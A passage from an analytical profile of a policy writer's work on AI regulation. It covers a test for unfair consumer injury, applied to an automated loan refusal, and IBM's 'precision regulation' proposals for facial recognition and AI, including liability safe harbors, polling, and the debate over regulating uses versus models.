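The regulator first asks whether there was an unfair consumer injury. To answer this, Hagemann and his colleagues use three categories of injury that Castro and McQuinn proposed to the FTC in comments for ITIF (2017). An autonomy violation exposes information that a person wanted to keep private. Discrimination is the use of personal information to deny someone something such as a job, a home or a loan. Economic harm is a financial loss from misused information, as in identity theft.

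The refused loan fits the definition of discrimination, but so does refusing a loan to someone who has defaulted on three previous ones. Classifying an injury by kind does not establish whether it was unfair. To decide that, the regulator needs another standard, such as the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which New and Castro cite. Under that statement, the agency would not act if a practice's benefits outweighed its harms.

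Next, the regulator identifies the kind of information involved. Castro and McQuinn connect each kind with particular injuries:

| Kind of information | Meaning | Likely injury |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Other people can perceive it first-hand | Autonomy violation |
| Observed | A third party records it, or the person supplies it | Autonomy violation or discrimination |
| Computed | Someone infers it from other information | Discrimination |
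| Associated | A third party attaches it to a person, without describing them | Economic harm |

The applicant's income and repayment history are observed information, and the model's estimate of the chance of default is computed information. The table connects both kinds with discrimination, as it should. But it connects observable information, such as a person's appearance, only with autonomy violations. Someone applying the table literally would miss discrimination by a lender that rejected people because of the skin colour visible in their photographs.

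The regulator then determines the company's level of collection and use. At level 0, the company neither collects nor uses personal information, and there is no potential for injury. At level 1, it collects information without using it, and the potential for injury is low. At level 2, it collects and uses information with no human involved, and the potential is also low. At level 3, it does both with a human involved, and the potential is high. The automated loan refusal is at level 2, but it would have been at level 3 if a loan officer had read the same file and refused the loan.

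That ranking doesn't fit the loan example. It makes sense for privacy, because most people mind a stranger reading their medical records more than a computer sorting them. But a refused applicant loses the loan whether a person or an algorithm decides. New and Castro themselves warn that a flawed algorithm could misjudge hundreds of applications a week at a bank branch, while one employee handles only a handful. They also suggest that a system for detecting card fraud should pass uncertain cases to a person. Under their ranking, adding that safeguard to the loan example would raise its potential injury from low to high.

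Hagemann and his colleagues accept that level 2 may call for a regulatory response, so the low rating does not exempt the bank. But a regulator who relied on the rating would give fully automated refusals too little attention.

If the regulator does find an unfair injury, New and Castro's remaining questions are more useful. The first is whether the bank had effective controls, such as confidence measures, to verify that the model worked as intended. The second is whether it could identify and correct harmful outcomes, for example by testing for bias. A bank that failed both tests and caused significant harm would face the heaviest sanctions. If the bank had done everything reasonable, the regulator would weigh the harm against the model's benefits before deciding on any penalty.

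The applicant's strongest protection is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is separate from this test. New and Castro say a lender clearly violates the act if it can't explain why its algorithm declined an application. This duty to explain is hard law and applies whatever level the case is on.

### Recommendations

Hagemann and his colleagues want policymakers to promote industry self-regulation as the way to develop best practices. They say any regulation should rest on "tangible and known costs and benefits, not hypotheticals". They want the FTC to adopt algorithmic accountability and keep favouring self-regulation over a general privacy law, but they advise against giving it rulemaking authority. (They presumably mean the quicker power that most agencies have, since the FTC already had a slow procedure for making rules on unfair practices.) They also recommend studying whether specific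 accountability rules could help in particular sectors.

These proposals are close to what he had told the FTC three months earlier. *The Consumer Welfare Implications Associated With the Use of Algorithmic Decision Tools* (Hagemann 2018) presented algorithmic accountability as a way to deal with harms without new laws or rules. His colleague Stapp had been more open to mandates. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* (Stapp 2018) suggested that mandates for confidence measures, proof of procedural regularity or error analysis might be necessary when a decision is important and the algorithm is complex. A neural network's refusal of a loan would be one such case. The guide, which Stapp co-wrote, proposes no such mandate.

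New and Castro do not think self-regulation is enough either, even combined with market forces and lawsuits. The people who run a parole system lose little when it wrongly keeps someone in prison, so they have little incentive to improve it. Driverless cars could do enough damage to justify regulation even if their makers try to be careful. An online jobs board might favour one race by relying on postal codes, without the company or the public noticing. Lending has some of the same problem as parole. A bank loses the profit on a good loan it refuses, as New and Castro point out, but the applicant may lose a house.

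The demand for known costs is also hard to reconcile with the Collingridge dilemma from the soft-law article, since a regulator who waits for proof of harm will usually act only after the technology has become expensive to change. The delay matters less for loans, where a bank can retrain its model and reconsider the applicants, than for an irreversible disaster.

Hagemann and his colleagues, however, define injury more broadly than the FTC often has. Their 2018 guide counts discrimination and the exposure of private information as injuries, even if the victim loses no money. In February 2026, two digital-rights groups, the Open Technology Institute (OTI) and EPIC, asked the agency to abandon what they called its outdated focus on immediate financial harm (OTI and EPIC 2026).

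## IBM: the proposal for precision regulation and his present role

Hagemann joined ICLE in May 2019 and left within about six months. His biographies don't include the date he moved to IBM, but by early November he was signing work as co-director of the IBM Policy Lab. He shared the title with Jean-Marc Leclerc, who headed IBM's European Union affairs team in Brussels and had earlier represented the technology and music industries.

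The Lab is IBM's in-house think tank. Both directors belonged to Government and Regulatory Affairs, the department that represents IBM to governments, and they wrote policy papers and a fortnightly newsletter. VentureBeat reported that the Lab started quietly in November 2019. IBM (2020) announced its formal launch on 22 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted a panel on regulation and trust.

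At IBM, Hagemann was writing for a company that sells AI. The papers he signed there state IBM's positions, and readers can't tell from them which parts he would have chosen himself.

### A first version for facial recognition

Precision regulation is IBM's name for rules that vary with the risk of a particular use of AI and with a company's role in it. IBM proposed it for illegal online content before Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, applied it to facial recognition. Axios covered the facial recognition proposal on 6 November 2019 in *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans*.

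In IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and Hagemann distinguish three technologies. Face detection finds a face in an image without identifying anyone, so it can count a crowd. Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Facial matching searches a database of many faces, which is how police might look for a suspect. Montgomery and Hagemann argue that it makes no sense to regulate a smartphone and a police body camera in the same way.

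IBM's proposal includes more hard law for companies than Hagemann had wanted while at Niskanen. Social media platforms would need a user's opt-in consent before scanning photos for that person's face, and regulators would punish platforms that ignored the rule. The Commerce Department would add facial recognition technology, especially products that match faces, to its export control list. Police forces would have to publish regular reports on their use of the technology. Mass surveillance and racial profiling would be prohibited for everyone.

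Privacy groups had walked out of the NTIA's talks in 2015 over consent, so IBM was now conceding part of what industry participants had refused. But under IBM's proposal, a shop sign that guessed a passer-by's age or gender would need only a notice, and people who objected could "simply walk away". IBM also had a commercial reason to compromise, because cities had begun to ban government use of facial recognition and, as Axios pointed out, the companies stood to gain from keeping the market open.

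### The January 2020 paper

Hagemann and Leclerc extended the approach to AI in general in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper carries no date, but Brody and Carville reported in *The next frontier in tech policy* (2020) that IBM released it on 21 January 2020, the day before the Davos panel. The European Commission was then preparing to legislate on AI, and the White House had just issued guidelines that favoured light regulation. Christopher Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs, told Brody and Carville that if companies said no or waited, governments would probably react to a later event with more prescriptive rules. The paper was therefore partly an attempt to secure moderate rules before governments imposed harsher ones.

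The framework has three pillars. A company's accountability should be proportionate to the application's risk and the company's role. Companies should be transparent about where and how they use AI and why it reaches its conclusions. They should test for bias and security before deployment and, where appropriate, again during use.

Hagemann and Leclerc distinguish providers from owners. A provider supplies an AI system or its components, such as software tools or an interface that lets other programs use a model. An owner controls or operates the system in use, and one company can be both. They would assign each duty to whoever can better control the possible harm, an approach that resembles the least-cost avoider in the driverless-car paper. New and Castro had made the operator responsible. IBM's version also gives duties to the provider, which is an improvement where the operator can't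 inspect what it has bought.

The distinction between owners and providers has become outdated in one respect. Hagemann and Leclerc count training a model among the owner's tasks, which made sense when a bank might train one on its own loan records. Now a company that trains a large general model and sells access to it does the work of both an owner and a provider, while its customers operate a system they didn't train.

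Companies would have five duties, and the work required would depend on the risk. They would judge the risk by the harm the intended use could cause, the level of automation and how far the user relies on the system.

| Duty | What companies would do | How binding the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI ethics official | Providers and owners name someone to oversee risk assessments and efforts to reduce harm | An expectation, with hopes that the market will encourage it |
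| Risk assessment | Providers and owners assess every system; for high-risk uses they keep a detailed record that others can audit | Close to a legal duty, but with no named regulator |
| Disclosure | They make a system's purpose clear, without revealing source code or trade secrets | A requirement by default, lighter for low-risk uses |
| Explanation | Systems that significantly affect individuals can explain their conclusions; companies keep records of input and training data | Close to a legal duty, but with no named regulator |
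| Bias testing | Providers and owners test before sale or deployment and afterwards, and correct what they find | Standards and incentives in place of new rules for AI |

Hagemann and Leclerc begin by saying that "it's past time to move from principles to policy", but under the fifth duty they write that governments can encourage good testing without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Governments would instead ask bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or CENELEC in Europe, to bring stakeholders together to write definitions, benchmarks and standards. They would also help pay for test beds where companies and researchers could work with communities that AI affects. This is largely the multistakeholder process from the soft-law article, with some public money added. Hagemann and Leclerc propose no penalty for a company that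 neglects any of the five duties, although existing laws on discrimination, safety and privacy would still apply.

IBM's press release was tougher than the paper. In it, IBM said "co-regulation" should reinforce the testing duty for higher-risk uses, with companies running the tests and government making spot checks. The paper mentions co-regulation only as a way to develop standards. It leaves out the spot checks, which would have given the testing duty some force.

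### The refused loan under IBM's duties

The bank in the earlier example used a model to reject an applicant, and no employee looked at the file. Suppose the bank bought that model from a software company. The bank is then the owner and the software company is the provider.

Both would appoint a lead AI ethics official. This would help the applicant only indirectly, since the official would be responsible for internal procedures and have no duty to hear complaints.

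The risk assessment would do more. A refused loan can seriously harm someone, the model decides alone, and the bank relies on it completely, so the system should count as high-risk on all three factors. IBM's framework avoids the strangest result of the Niskanen test, under which automated refusals counted as less risky than a loan officer's. The bank would have to document its assessment in detail and keep the record for a minimum period. But the bank would make the first judgment of risk itself, and if it called the model low-risk, it would need to do only a cursory review. Hagemann and Leclerc don't specify who would check that first judgment.

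Under the disclosure duty, the bank would tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide on loans. Under the explanation duty, the system would have to explain how and why it refused this loan. The bank would also make available, in terms an applicant could understand, the system's confidence measures, levels of procedural regularity and error analysis. Stapp had suggested possible mandates for the same three items in 2018. American lenders already have to give reasons for a refusal, so the error analysis would probably be the most useful addition for the applicant.

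The software company would test for bias before the sale, and testing would continue at the bank. Deciding what counts as bias is difficult. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. It would meet a standard that requires equal treatment of everyone who would repay, but not one that requires equal approval rates. Hagemann and Leclerc leave the choice of standard to the bodies that write them, although that choice is at least as political as it is technical.

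None of the five duties would give the applicant a way to dispute the refusal, although Hagemann and Levey had asked for one in 2017.

### Protection from liability

Hagemann and Leclerc want companies to adopt recognised standards voluntarily, and suggest rewarding them with "various levels of liability safe harbor protections". A safe harbor shields a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions, which here would be following globally recognised standards and obtaining certification. If someone then sued the company, it could produce its certificate, and the court would limit the damages or dismiss the claim, depending on the level of protection.

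The paper doesn't specify those levels or the claims they would cover. Hagemann and Leclerc insist that anything discrimination law prohibits should remain prohibited when a machine makes the decision, so the shield presumably would not defeat a claim of racial discrimination, though it might defeat one that the bank had carelessly relied on an inaccurate model.

The protection would repay companies for the cost of certification, which gives them a reason to follow a standard that nobody can enforce. Liu describes a similar bargain that several American states have made on cybersecurity. But people harmed by a certified system could lose some or all of their compensation. Companies would also have less reason to do better than the standard, which is a particular concern if they helped to write it.

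In the driverless-car paper, Hagemann and Thierer called immunity a last resort, but IBM's paper offers a conditional form of it from the start. IBM's own language on immunity has also been inconsistent. In a position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, the company uses the slogan "Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability".

### The polling

To show public support, IBM cites a survey that the Policy Lab commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult. In it, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "a precision regulation approach for technology", while fewer than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. Sixty percent of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI. About two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans favoured rules such as risk assessments, bias testing before deployment and notice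 that a company is using AI to make decisions.

Neither the paper nor IBM's press release gives the survey's sample size, the European countries covered or the wording of the questions. The wording matters most for the first result. "Precision regulation" is IBM's own term, and if the survey asked people to choose between precise and broad rules, many would have picked the precise ones without a view on AI. The support for particular rules is better evidence, since respondents could at least tell what a risk assessment or a notice would involve.

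In 2017, when polls showed large majorities of Americans in favor of national AI regulation, Hagemann treated the results as a symptom of panic. In 2020, he and Leclerc cited a somewhat smaller majority to support their case for regulation.

### Uses or models

IBM's central claim is that the law should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Montgomery (2023) defended this claim before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 with the example of a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or build an airplane. She argued that the rules for desks and airplanes do not depend primarily on the wrench.

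Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed at the same hearing and proposed that a government agency license models above a certain level of capability. Dario Amodei's 2026 proposal to let government block risky training goes further in the same direction. Both would have government act before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose, because some dangers come with the model itself. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, rules on use will restrain law-abiding customers much more than criminals. A customer also can't easily repair a fault that the developer built in. IBM's airplane example doesn't fit its argument well either, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies engines and propellers as well as complete aircraft.

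In the German position paper, IBM warns that licensing would raise costs, disadvantage smaller firms and open-source developers, and entrench the market power of a few large companies. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), its advice to the Trump administration, adds that nobody has robust evidence of the risks from openly available model weights. IBM cites a 2024 RAND report which, in its summary, found that leading models gave would-be biological attackers nothing they could not get from a web search.

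The point about large companies is persuasive, since they can afford a licence more easily than a university can. But IBM has a stake in the matter because it owns Red Hat, an open-source software company. The RAND finding is now much weaker support, because far more capable models have replaced the ones it concerns.

IBM also makes exceptions to its principle. The 2019 essay would restrict exports of face-matching products partly because of what they can do, and the 2025 submission accepts export controls on AI hardware. In both cases, the government would control the tool because it can't supervise its use abroad. That reasoning applies at least as well to a powerful model that anyone in the world can download, though controls on chips are probably easier to enforce.

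IBM's approach works well for lending, because a bank is easy to identify and its duties are established. Arvind Krishna, who succeeded Rometty as chief executive, says in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that banking regulators did not treat AI as a different technology and were always going to regulate its use. The approach is much less convincing where the user is anonymous.

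### Later talks and IBM's 2025 submission

Hagemann's own remarks from 2020 are mostly about standards. In an interview for TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, around February, he said the Lab would work with industry and with governments that already had regulatory frameworks. He wanted companies to test for bias early in development and regularly afterwards. He expected corporate customers to adopt AI very slowly unless they trusted it, which gives IBM a commercial reason to want credible rules.

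Later in 2020 he spoke by video to about forty people from ASME, an American engineering society that writes technical standards. He described soft law as the new norm in governance and urged standards organisations to comment publicly on AI policy. On regulating AI, he said, "Once the genie is out of the bottle, it's tough to put back in." He could have meant that governments should act early on AI, which he had resisted at Niskanen, or equally that a bad rule is hard to repeal. The society's summary of the talk doesn't make clear which he meant. Hagemann has since discussed AI and quantum computing on a podcast of ITI, a technology trade association, and spoken about AI at a Federalist Society lunch in New Orleans.

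Montgomery signed IBM's submission on 28 February 2025, and Hagemann's name does not appear in it. In it, IBM keeps the principle of regulating by risk and asks for clearly different obligations for "developers" and "deployers", terms that fit present-day AI better than "providers" and "owners". IBM also asks that people be told when they are dealing with AI, and that the datasets developers used to train it be disclosed.

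By 2025 IBM had become more cautious about enforcement. In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc wanted auditable assessments of high-risk systems, and the press release added government spot checks. IBM called for "regular audits of algorithms" in a text on its *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page, apparently from 2024, though companies could conduct those audits themselves. In 2025 it suggested voluntary impact assessments, opposed mandatory third-party audits, and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. IBM may have changed its position partly to suit its audience, since the new administration had promised to remove burdens on AI companies.

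Under this version, the refused loan would still count as what IBM calls a "consequential decision". But the bank could choose whether to assess its model, and if Congress followed IBM's advice, a state probably could not require an assessment.

### His present role

The most recent datable evidence of Hagemann's post is from 2024. That September, BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, co-hosted a conference in Washington that Tournas describes in *Soft Law Summit Recap* (2024). The nonprofit's speaker profile of Hagemann, apparently for this event, gives his title as Global AI Policy Issue Lead at IBM and also calls him an AI policy executive and co-director of the Policy Lab. An undated Tech Council of Australia notice for a discussion in Canberra describes him as IBM's global lead for AI policy, responsible for its dealings with governments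 worldwide on AI regulation.

The 2024 profile was about two years old by December 2026, so it is not proof that he still holds the post. IBM's government affairs page names nine team members, including Leclerc but not Hagemann. His absence from such a short list does not show that he has left.
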